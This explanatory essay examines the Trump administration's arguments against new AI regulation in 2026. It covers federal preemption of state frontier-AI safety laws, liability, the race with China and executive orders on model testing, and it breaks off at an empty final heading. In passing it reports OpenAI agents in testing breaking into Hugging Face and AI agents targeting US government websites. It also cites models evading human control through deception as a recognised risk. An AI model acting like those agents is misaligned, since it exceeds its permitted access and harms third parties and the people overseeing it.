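# The Trump administration's case against new AI regulation, and its conflict with state safety laws

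## Who can make rules for AI in the United States?

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI). Since January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has opposed new rules for AI developers, arguing that existing law is enough and that more regulation would help China. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Trump wrote on September 14, 2026, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*. The day before, he had acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for the largest AI developers, according to Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer, *Who gets to regulate AI?*, and the administration is trying to override many state AI laws. Members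 of the newly elected Congress have shown interest in regulating AI, Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favors light regulation. Trump, who also favors light regulation, could veto any bill they pass.

### Statutes, regulations and executive orders

A federal statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs. If the president vetoes it, two-thirds of each house can enact it anyway. Within the limits of the Constitution, a statute can put duties on private companies, create crimes, set up a regulator and override state law, which covers nearly everything at issue in this dispute. Unless it has an expiry date, it stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down.

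An agency regulation is a rule that a federal agency writes under power given to it by a statute. It binds private companies much as a statute does, but it cannot go further than Congress allowed. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to follow certain steps before issuing a rule, which usually means publishing a draft and taking public comments. A court can throw out a rule if the agency skipped these steps. Regulations therefore tend to take months or years.

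An executive order is a written directive from the president. No statute defines the term or gives the president a general power to issue such orders, according to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service primer. An order has legal effect only if it rests on a power that the president holds under Article II of the Constitution or that Congress has delegated by statute. When the president's authority is in doubt, courts turn to Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion on President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Under Jackson's framework, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

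In practice, an executive order is a strong tool inside the federal government but a weak one outside it. The president runs the Justice Department and can tell its lawyers which cases to bring. Trump did so in Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025, which directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. To impose a duty on a private company, an order normally has to rely on a statute that already lets the government make demands of that company. A later president can generally revoke an order with a signature, and Congress can cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated.

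An executive order cannot repeal a state law, because state legislatures have their own lawmaking power and do not work for the president.

### When federal law overrides state law

Federal law outranks state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the laws of the United States "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them even when state law says otherwise. Valid federal law therefore preempts, or displaces, a state law that conflicts with it or that regulates a field the federal law occupies.

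The Supreme Court once explained the idea with an example about avocados, retold in *Federal Preemption*, another Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023). Suppose a federal law forbids selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil, and a state law forbids selling those with less than 8 percent. A grocer in that state could obey both laws only by not selling avocados, so the state law gives way.

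Sometimes Congress writes into a statute that it overrides state law on a subject, and the dispute is then over how far the wording reaches. When a statute has no such clause, a court has to infer what Congress meant. It may find that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or that federal rules on the subject are so thorough that they leave the states no room to regulate. Nuclear safety is an example of the second kind, where even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is invalid. But the area closed to the states can be narrower than expected. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear laboratory after plutonium had contaminated an employee, partly because Congress had given people injured in nuclear accidents no federal remedy.

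In all these cases, judges try to determine what Congress intended. They sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional power to protect health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues point out that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

Only a federal statute, a treaty or a regulation that an agency adopted under authority from Congress can displace state law in this way, Addicting Info notes, so an executive order cannot do it by itself. The administration wants to remove state rules while keeping federal rules for AI developers to a minimum. That makes displacement harder, because where there is no federal rule on a subject, there is usually little for a state law to conflict with. Even without a federal AI statute, the government can ask a court to strike down a particular state law that violates the Constitution, for instance its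 protection of free speech.

Whether Congress should preempt state law is a separate and much older dispute, and few of the arguments are specific to AI. Supporters of broad preemption usually cite the benefits of a single national rule and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be able to try different policies. They also argue that state governments are more accountable to their voters and that lawsuits under state law catch harms that regulators failed to foresee.

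### Duties before harm and penalties after it

Legal rules also differ in when they apply. An advance duty applies before any harm occurs, and it falls on careful and careless companies alike. For example, before a company can sell a new brand-name drug in the United States, it has to put the drug through extensive clinical testing, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve both the drug and its label. After-the-fact enforcement includes lawsuits over injuries, as well as criminal prosecutions and agency action following a suspected violation. A patient who is injured after taking an approved drug, and who believes the label should have carried a stronger warning, can sue the manufacturer under state law.

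American drug law combines federal duties that apply before anyone is harmed with state lawsuits afterward, and the two can conflict. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient's suit against a brand-name manufacturer go ahead because the company could have strengthened its label without waiting for the FDA. Makers of generic drugs could not have added a warning, because federal law requires their labels to match the brand-name label. In two cases, decided in 2011 and 2013, the Court held that federal law preempted the claims of patients harmed by generic drugs. An injured patient's right to sue may therefore depend on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand-name or the generic version. A federal advance duty for AI could likewise take away a remedy under state law as well as add a protection, depending on how Congress drafts it.

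An advance duty might require an AI company to publish a safety plan, or to test a model for dangerous abilities before release. After-the-fact enforcement would look more like a Pennsylvania case that Addicting Info describes, in which the attorney general used existing law to sue the operator of a chatbot that had presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. Fear of a lawsuit also makes companies more careful beforehand. But a testing or reporting duty gives the government information while there is still time to act on it, whereas a lawsuit generally reveals it only after somebody has been hurt. Advance duties also burden every company they cover, including the many that would never have caused any harm.

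When Trump says that the government already has the power it needs, he is referring to the authority that agencies, prosecutors and courts have to enforce laws not written for AI. Most of that authority applies after something has gone wrong. The state laws that cover the largest developers also require them to act beforehand, and the two sides disagree most about these requirements.

### What kinds of AI law the states have

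States have passed hundreds of AI-related laws, but only a few concern the safety of the most powerful systems. These few, the state safety laws, require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to reduce or disclose severe risks. They include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws.

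The rest of the state laws deal with different problems. Some states regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or public benefits, mainly because of concerns about discrimination. Colorado's law is the best known of these. Dozens of states either require labels on AI-generated political advertisements or ban deceptive synthetic media (often called deepfakes) close to an election. Others target particular harms, such as AI-generated sexual images, chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, and AI companions for children.

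These kinds of law are best considered separately. Most state AI laws have nothing to do with frontier models, so a large total is poor evidence of the burden on a frontier developer. Legal objections to one kind of law also don't easily carry over to another. A federal court has blocked parts of Montana's law on election deepfakes, one of several such laws that opponents have challenged on free speech grounds. The same objection may be much weaker against a rule on hiring software, and whether it would work against a duty to publish a safety plan is a separate question.

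### Frontier models and the Biden order

By late 2026 the leading AI models can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures open for decades. Lawmakers who want to regulate such models need a definition that a company can apply to its own model, ideally before building it. The usual definition is based on the amount of computing power used in training.

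The federal government's first attempt to make rules for AI was an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). It gave three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. The state safety laws address broadly the same dangers. Under the order, a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities, presumably because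 safeguards can fail.

"Serious risk" is hard to measure, so the order also set a computing threshold. Until the Commerce Department replaced it, the reporting rules applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The order separately covered any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of exactly that size would take just under 12 days to reach the general threshold. Developers can estimate the amount of computation before training begins, but it is only a rough measure of danger because better methods can make a model more capable without more computation.

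The duty itself was to report. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies that were developing these models, or that showed an intent to, to keep the government informed about several things:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that help determine its outputs, and how the company kept them secure;
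- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to find flaws and dangerous behavior, along with any steps the company had taken in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster. This duty applied before release, but it was mild compared with the rules for medicines because the reporting section gave the government no power to refuse or delay a release.

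The section relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, notes that this Cold War statute gives presidents special powers for national defense. Biden needed a statute because a president cannot require private companies to provide test results by order alone. It was debatable whether a law about defense production could support a continuing duty to report on AI safety. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then published a draft regulation in September 2024, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and invited comments on it.

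Trump revoked the Biden order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, with another order, which a note in the U.S. Code identifies as Order 14148. Three days later he signed one titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The government web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists it and describes the country as being in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Neither order needed a vote in Congress. Had the reporting duty been in a statute of its own, Trump would have had to persuade both houses to repeal it.

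## Why does the administration say AI needs no new regulation?

Officials have made the administration's case in pieces, through speeches, interviews, testimony and social media posts. Put together, the pieces form an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Staying ahead of China is the most important goal of AI policy. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made this point in May 2026, and Trump repeated it on September 13 and 21.
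2. New rules would slow American developers down. Vice President JD Vance argued this in Paris in February 2025, and Sriram Krishnan, a departing White House adviser, did so in July 2026.
3. The government already has enough criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Trump wrote this on September 14, 2026, and Attorney General Todd Blanche defended the criminal half of the claim on September 15 and 27.
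4. Companies will be careful because they are liable, meaning that they have to pay for harm they cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress this on September 15.
5. Many warnings about AI are exaggerated, or serve the interests of the companies that issue them. Vance hinted at this in Paris, and Sacks, Bessent and Trump have since said it more bluntly.

Therefore, the federal government should not put new legal duties on AI developers.

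The argument is that new AI rules would do more harm than good. If the race with China matters most and rules slow American companies, new rules would do a lot of harm. If existing law and liability already keep companies in check, or if the dangers are mostly imaginary, new rules would add little. Someone could accept all this and still think AI is quite dangerous. But a rule that barely slows companies may be worth having even for a small benefit, so the argument needs to show both that new rules would do a lot of harm and that they would add little.

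### From Paris to September 2026

Vance made an early version of this argument on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and said nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". He added that safety concerns still had a place, but suggested that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

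In October 2025 Sacks wrote that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Sacks has also relied heavily on the race with China. He told Politico in May 2026 that the United States is not the only country with advanced AI labs and that "we have to win this AI race", according to CyberScoop's *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (2026).

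The next month Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its opening lines credit America's lead in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Krishnan then told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would put "sand in the gears" of innovation. He preferred a voluntary arrangement in which AI companies, chipmakers and cybersecurity experts would work with government agencies to find security risks before release.

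Events then made it harder to argue about AI regulation only in the abstract. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his concerns, said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Pringle (2026) writes in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 percent, which he called low. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down.

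On September 13 Trump told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", as Superville and Tang report. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. In another post he warned, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" AI spending accounts for a large share of economic growth in his second term, according to CP24's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Vance said the same morning, "I don't think Americans should be scared of anything."

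Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters at the White House on September 15 that "a lot of criminal laws" can apply to AI and that the Justice Department would investigate anybody associated with AI who broke them, according to WSAU's *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations* (2026). But he ruled out a larger role, saying, "We're prosecutors, not regulators." Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *ABD Adalet Bakanlığı, yapay zekayla bağlantılı suçları soruşturacağını açıkladı*, adds that he said the department had already charged people in many cases involving AI. Later that month, AI agents targeted US government websites. Blanche still rejected calls for new laws on September 27, saying "We don't need it" (Charles, 2026, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*) and that prosecutors had the tools they needed (Bacall, 2026, *AG Blanche rejects calls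 for new AI laws*).

In Paris, Vance could treat the danger as speculation and talk mostly about the harm regulation would cause. By September 2026, officials had to say what the government would do about incidents that had already happened, so they put more emphasis on criminal law and liability.

### The scholarly case for waiting

Economists and legal scholars have made several of these points more carefully than the officials have.

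One argument concerns timing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. Early in a technology's life, governments can easily change its course but don't know which harms to prevent. By the time they know, change has become expensive. The case for waiting is based mainly on that early ignorance. For instance, if Congress wrote a computing threshold into a statute and it went out of date, correcting it might take years.

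Waiting is also risky, however, especially when the damage would be hard to undo. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about a new technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. If the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress becomes a reason to adopt it more slowly. Trump draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the size of the AI boom. But their result depends on how large the damage might be, which nobody can measure well in advance.

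Other research supports Vance's suspicion of established companies. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Even a well-meant rule can favor large companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and paperwork over more sales. When the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used. Within a week, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. These effects had faded overall by the end of 2018 but lasted in advertising.

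Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that large labs must not achieve regulatory capture "because that will stop innovation", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). This is a good objection to a licensing system that every small developer would have to go through. It has less force against the state safety laws, which cover only the largest developers and so burden established companies while exempting most of their smaller rivals.

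The third line of scholarship is a defense of general law. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a course on "the law of the horse". Such a course could cover cases about horse sales, horse kicks and bad veterinary care, but students would learn more by studying the general law of contracts, injuries and professional negligence. Easterbrook thought lawmakers understood the internet too poorly to write good special rules for it. General law has the advantage that lawmakers don't have to predict the technology. The law against fraud, for example, covers fraud committed with AI, and it doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

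Some of the industry's critics also want to keep AI companies under general law. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies are announcing plans to build "illegally dangerous products" while asking for special treatment: immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator only for AI, and preemption of state laws. Her argument supports the administration's confidence in existing law but not its campaign against the states, because state laws against harmful products and business practices are a large part of existing law.

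### Would liability make companies careful?

Bessent told the committee that the best way to guarantee safety is that "the creators are liable for what ...". On CNBC six days later, he imagined a lab that predicts a 10 percent chance of an extinction-level event and asks the government to take away its liability. He said the administration would refuse.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when this approach succeeds. Liability works better than regulation when companies know more about their risks than a regulator could, and it saves public money because courts act only when somebody sues. It works less well than regulation when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit.

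Developers know more about their own models than any agency does, which favors Bessent's position, but their limited ability to pay counts against it. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $1 billion. A $2 billion precaution that removes the risk therefore isn't worth buying for the owners, even though it would save the public far more than it costs. In Bessent's own example of human extinction, no one would be left to sue. He gives a good reason not to exempt AI companies from liability, but he doesn't show that liability is enough.

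It is also unclear who would pay. Sina's Chinese-language report *特朗普拟以法律责任约束AI行业，失控模型谁担责成焦点* (2026) notes that the administration's reliance on liability sets up a dispute over whether the developer of a runaway model or the business that deployed it should bear the loss. If courts put most of the loss on the business, the developer has less reason to be careful. The business would then have to demand safer models, which is difficult if it can't inspect them.

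Fear of penalties can also make companies keep quiet. In November the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, advised agencies to limit for 12 months the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report serious incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of Emergent, a software company. Officials reportedly worried that the threat of agency action was discouraging companies from sharing information. If the report is right, the advice concerned agency action rather than private lawsuits, so it doesn't directly contradict Bessent. But it suggests that penalties alone were not giving the government the information it wanted.

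In a talk at Colgate University in September, former President Barack Obama objected to the reliance on lawsuits. He summarized the administration's view as "If it turns out to be dangerous, people will just sue them", and replied, "That's not how we treat airlines or drug companies or food companies." Obama's point is that the country normally uses both lawsuits and duties that companies must meet before harm occurs, as it does in all three of those industries.

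Krishnan had already given the administration's answer for medicines, which is that requiring approval takes too long. Serious research supports this view. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked had sharply cut the number of new drugs, and that it cost patients more than it saved them. The drug approval system may suit AI models even less well. A drug trial tests a product for a particular disease, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, and its developer may replace it within months.

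Food regulation is the more useful comparison. Most foods go on sale without government approval, but a 2011 federal law requires most food manufacturers to identify the hazards in their process and write a plan for controlling them. A duty to publish a safety plan for a frontier model is much more like this requirement than like drug approval. Krishnan's objection to an "FDA for AI" therefore largely doesn't apply to lighter advance requirements.

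### Can prosecutors do the work of regulators?

Trump claims both criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Blanche claims only criminal power and says his department will not regulate. Both statements can be true because other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, regulate business. But the administration would then have to say which agency would regulate AI companies and what it could require. On September 21 Trump named the Justice Department and "other Law Enforcement bodies", which would "rein things in if we have to". According to CyberScoop, he did not specify their legal authority or what he would not allow.

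The government's existing power is often enough to punish a person who uses AI to commit a crime, and Blanche can point to cases in which prosecutors have done so. It is harder to use against a company whose system does damage that nobody intended. Bessent reasonably called the Hugging Face attack the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", but that doesn't necessarily make the managers guilty of a crime, because many criminal statutes require proof of intent or knowledge. Prosecutors also generally can't order a company that has broken no law to test a model.

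One could defend the administration by saying that it does act before harm. Trump wrote on September 14 that it had stopped AI people such as Amodei "from doing bad, or potentially bad, 'things'", according to KSL. But stopping something that is only potentially bad is what a regulator does, which fits poorly with the claim that AI needs no regulation. By July, the administration had stepped in to delay the release of some advanced models on national security grounds, and *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* reports that critics asked whether it was informally using the influence it refused to write into rules. Informal pressure can adapt faster than a statute, but it gives companies no published standard to plan around and makes the result depend heavily on who is president. Trump seems comfortable with that, since he has named a strong president as the guardrail.

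### Does winning the race make AI safer?

On September 13 Trump said that winning the AI race would help to address the risks of AI. That depends on the risk. If the main danger is that the Chinese government will control the most powerful systems, an American lead reduces it directly. A lead does much less to reduce the risk of accidents. The United States was ahead when agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked Hugging Face.

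A lead could still reduce accidents by giving the leader time to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team whose capability exceeds its nearest rival's by more than 1 can take full precautions and still win, even if the rival takes none. A team with a smaller lead could lose the race if it took full precautions.

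A large lead can make AI safer if the leader uses some of it to take precautions. Trump has promised not to "stifle Growth", and he treats nearly any slowdown as helping China. A country that follows this policy keeps its lead but gets little safety from it unless its companies choose to slow down.

Bessent says of the AI companies, "They can slow down any time they want to." This is true of a single company, but in the model a team's choices depend on its nearest rival, and OpenAI's nearest rivals include other American companies. Each of them might prefer that all of them slow down, but be unwilling to go first and fall behind. A rule that applied equally to all American developers would remove much of this problem. It would reduce the American lead over China, but no American company would fall behind another because of it. In its argument, the administration treats the country as a single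 competitor, and so mostly overlooks this.

The race also has no agreed end. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" doesn't specify when the United States will have won and can be more careful. The size of the lead also depends on the measure. According to CyberScoop, experts believe China's best models are behind, but its mid-range models are often cheaper and can sometimes outperform stronger ones because users can afford to run them for longer.

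### Amodei's proposal and the administration's replies

Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, disputes the idea that slowing down is simply a loss. It proposes a three-step framework to slow development and leave more time to manage the risks. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the competing companies OpenAI and xAI, endorsed it immediately. Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies work on voluntary standards. He also wrote that the US government would need to help coordinate safety standards across countries and make them legally binding. Coxon said that Chinese researchers are looking at the same problems and may come to the same conclusion about slowing down.

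The administration has rejected international regulation most firmly. On September 22, Trump spoke against "globalist" control of AI and declared that the United States would keep racing to lead (Datoc, 2026, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*). A serious argument for his position is that an agreement China signed and then secretly broke could be worse than none. That risk is a reason to insist on ways of checking compliance, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

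Bessent replied that the labs want to slow down in exchange for "a waiver on liability". Amodei had asked for a waiver to protect conversations between competitors, which antitrust law can treat as collusion. It would not have stopped an injured person from suing Anthropic, so Bessent misdescribed the request. His complaint has some basis for OpenAI, which had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms caused by AI, according to FedScoop.

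At the end of September Trump accepted a form of coordination without legal force, a voluntary accord signed by AI company executives under which the industry would in effect police itself, Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Trump has called it "morally binding". His new task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on October 15, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A moral commitment may hold while it is easy to keep, but it is weakest when one company could gain a great deal by breaking it. Amodei wanted binding standards for that situation.

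The last argument is that the warnings are exaggerated or self-serving. Trump has compared people who fear that "AI is going to kill us" to environmentalists worried about climate change, which he also considers a false alarm. Krishnan complained more mildly that companies talk too much about worst cases and too little about what AI could do for health care and productivity. Bessent instead accepts the 10 percent figure for the sake of argument and concludes that the labs must stay liable. His argument is more careful because it doesn't depend on knowing that the disaster won't happen.

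A company's motives are a reason to examine its proposals closely, but they aren't evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Coxon's warning is harder to explain as a commercial strategy because he had already left Anthropic when he gave it. It also makes sense to judge each request separately. Limits on liability and the preemption of state laws would plainly benefit the companies that ask for them. A binding duty to slow down would burden Anthropic and OpenAI, so Sacks's theory of regulatory capture has to explain why they would want it.

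## How hands-off has federal policy been in practice?

Federal AI policy has been very hands-off, if measured by the legal duties it creates. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists 11 executive orders Trump signed between January 20, 2025 and June 2, 2026, and none of them puts a general duty on AI developers. Several help the industry, for example by speeding up permits for data centers and promoting exports of American AI. Over the same period, though, the administration attached conditions to the AI it buys and arranged to test new models before release. In October 2026 it also told companies they must report security incidents. Congress did not vote on any of these measures.

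### Clearing away the Biden policy

Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial ...", set the goal for later federal policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or cancel anything that conflicted with that goal. Officials had 180 days to write an action plan. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management, had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on the government's own AI.

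The order bound only federal agencies, and it had less regulation to remove than its title suggests. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and the Commerce Department's reporting rule was still a draft.

OMB issued its new memos on April 3, 2025. The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and keeps much of the Biden approach. It applies strict conditions to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact in writing. Afterward, the agency must monitor the system, keep humans in charge of it and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using a system that falls short unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The administration therefore accepts requirements to take precautions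 in advance for its own agencies, though it rejects such requirements for the companies that build the models.

The second memo, M-25-22, covers the AI that agencies buy. It bars vendors from training commercial AI on the government's nonpublic data without the agency's explicit consent. It also requires agencies to favor American AI and to write contracts that let them switch vendors. These terms apply only to companies that sell to the government. Neither memo covers national security systems.

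### The Action Plan and the order on "woke AI"

The administration's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025, recommends more than 90 federal actions. Its three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The plan has no legal force of its own, so agencies can carry out its recommendations only under powers they already have.

The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sums up the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". That summary is accurate but incomplete. The plan also asked the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on understanding and controlling AI systems. It recommended requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from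 suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The administration evidently thought that some dangers needed federal attention before any harm occurred.

Trump signed three orders on the day of the release. One dealt with data center permits and another with AI exports. The third, Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", set two principles for the large language models that agencies buy. A model has to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis. It also has to be ideologically neutral, which means its developer may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

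Agencies enforce these principles through their contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because a model violated them and the vendor failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of taking the model out of service. OMB issued its guidance, M-26-04, on December 11, 2025 and gave agencies three months to update their purchasing policies. The guidance was milder than the order's title suggests. Vendors can largely comply by handing over documents, such as a summary of how they trained and tested the model, and by giving users a way to report bad answers. They generally don't have to reveal a model's weights.

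Order 14319 says the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private marketplace. But a company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for everyone than to keep a separate version for the government, and the purchasing rule would then affect the public too. "Neutral" is also a vague standard, so officials have a lot of room to decide who has broken it. The order goes further in one respect than the state safety laws, which concern severe risks and don't address whether a model's answers are politically balanced.

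Most leading developers want the government as a customer. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the War Department announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms because the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose" and Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

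### How the order of June 2026 came about

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software, and strictly limited who could use it. The warning sped up the administration's work on AI security, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com story. The law firm Jones Walker notes that on April 30 the administration blocked an expansion of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with selected organizations.

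Officials had by then drafted an order creating a regular process for reviewing such models. The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it on May 21. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the executives already on planes, it called the event off. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke with Trump in the hours before he withdrew the order, according to Tech Policy Press, which cites The Washington Post. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

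The draft that alarmed them was mostly about the government's own computer security. Its section on AI companies let them give the government access to a model 90 days before release if they wished. Frazier and Rozenshtein call this about as modest a federal response as possible, and conclude that "voluntary" was the most this White House would accept rather than a starting point. They also take the objections seriously. A company that joined would release its models later than one that didn't. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months, so a small testing office could have had all six to review at once.

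Trump signed a revised order, number 14409, in private on June 2. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) calls the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft, while *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it scaled back. Both descriptions are fair. The wording changed very little, apart from a new role for the Commerce Department, but the review period, which the companies cared about most, fell from 90 days to no more than 30.

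### What the order does

The order gave several agencies 60 days to set up a testing scheme. The White House text describes how it should work:

- The agencies develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
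- A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that standard.
- If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

A developer can decline at every step of the scheme. The NSA also looks only at cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's definition of a dangerous model extended to help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control.

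Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the text never defines a trusted partner or limits how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. The 30-day period comes before release to the partners, although many news reports described it as a review before public release. In principle, the government and a developer could agree never to release a model to the public. The text also gives no instructions for what should happen if testers find something dangerous.

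In Section 3(c) of the order, the administration promises the industry that the testing provisions cannot be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration gave up little by promising this. Just Security notes that the president could not lawfully have created a licensing system with this order anyway, because it relies on no statute that would allow one. Congress can still pass a licensing law.

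Section 3(c) also does not stop an official from calling a company and asking it to delay a model. The company could not sue under that clause, because the order's final section bars anyone from enforcing any part of the order against the government in court.

The binding parts of the order apply to the government itself. Trump told agencies to improve their network security, the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies can voluntarily coordinate fixes for software flaws, and the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

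### The unpublished testing framework

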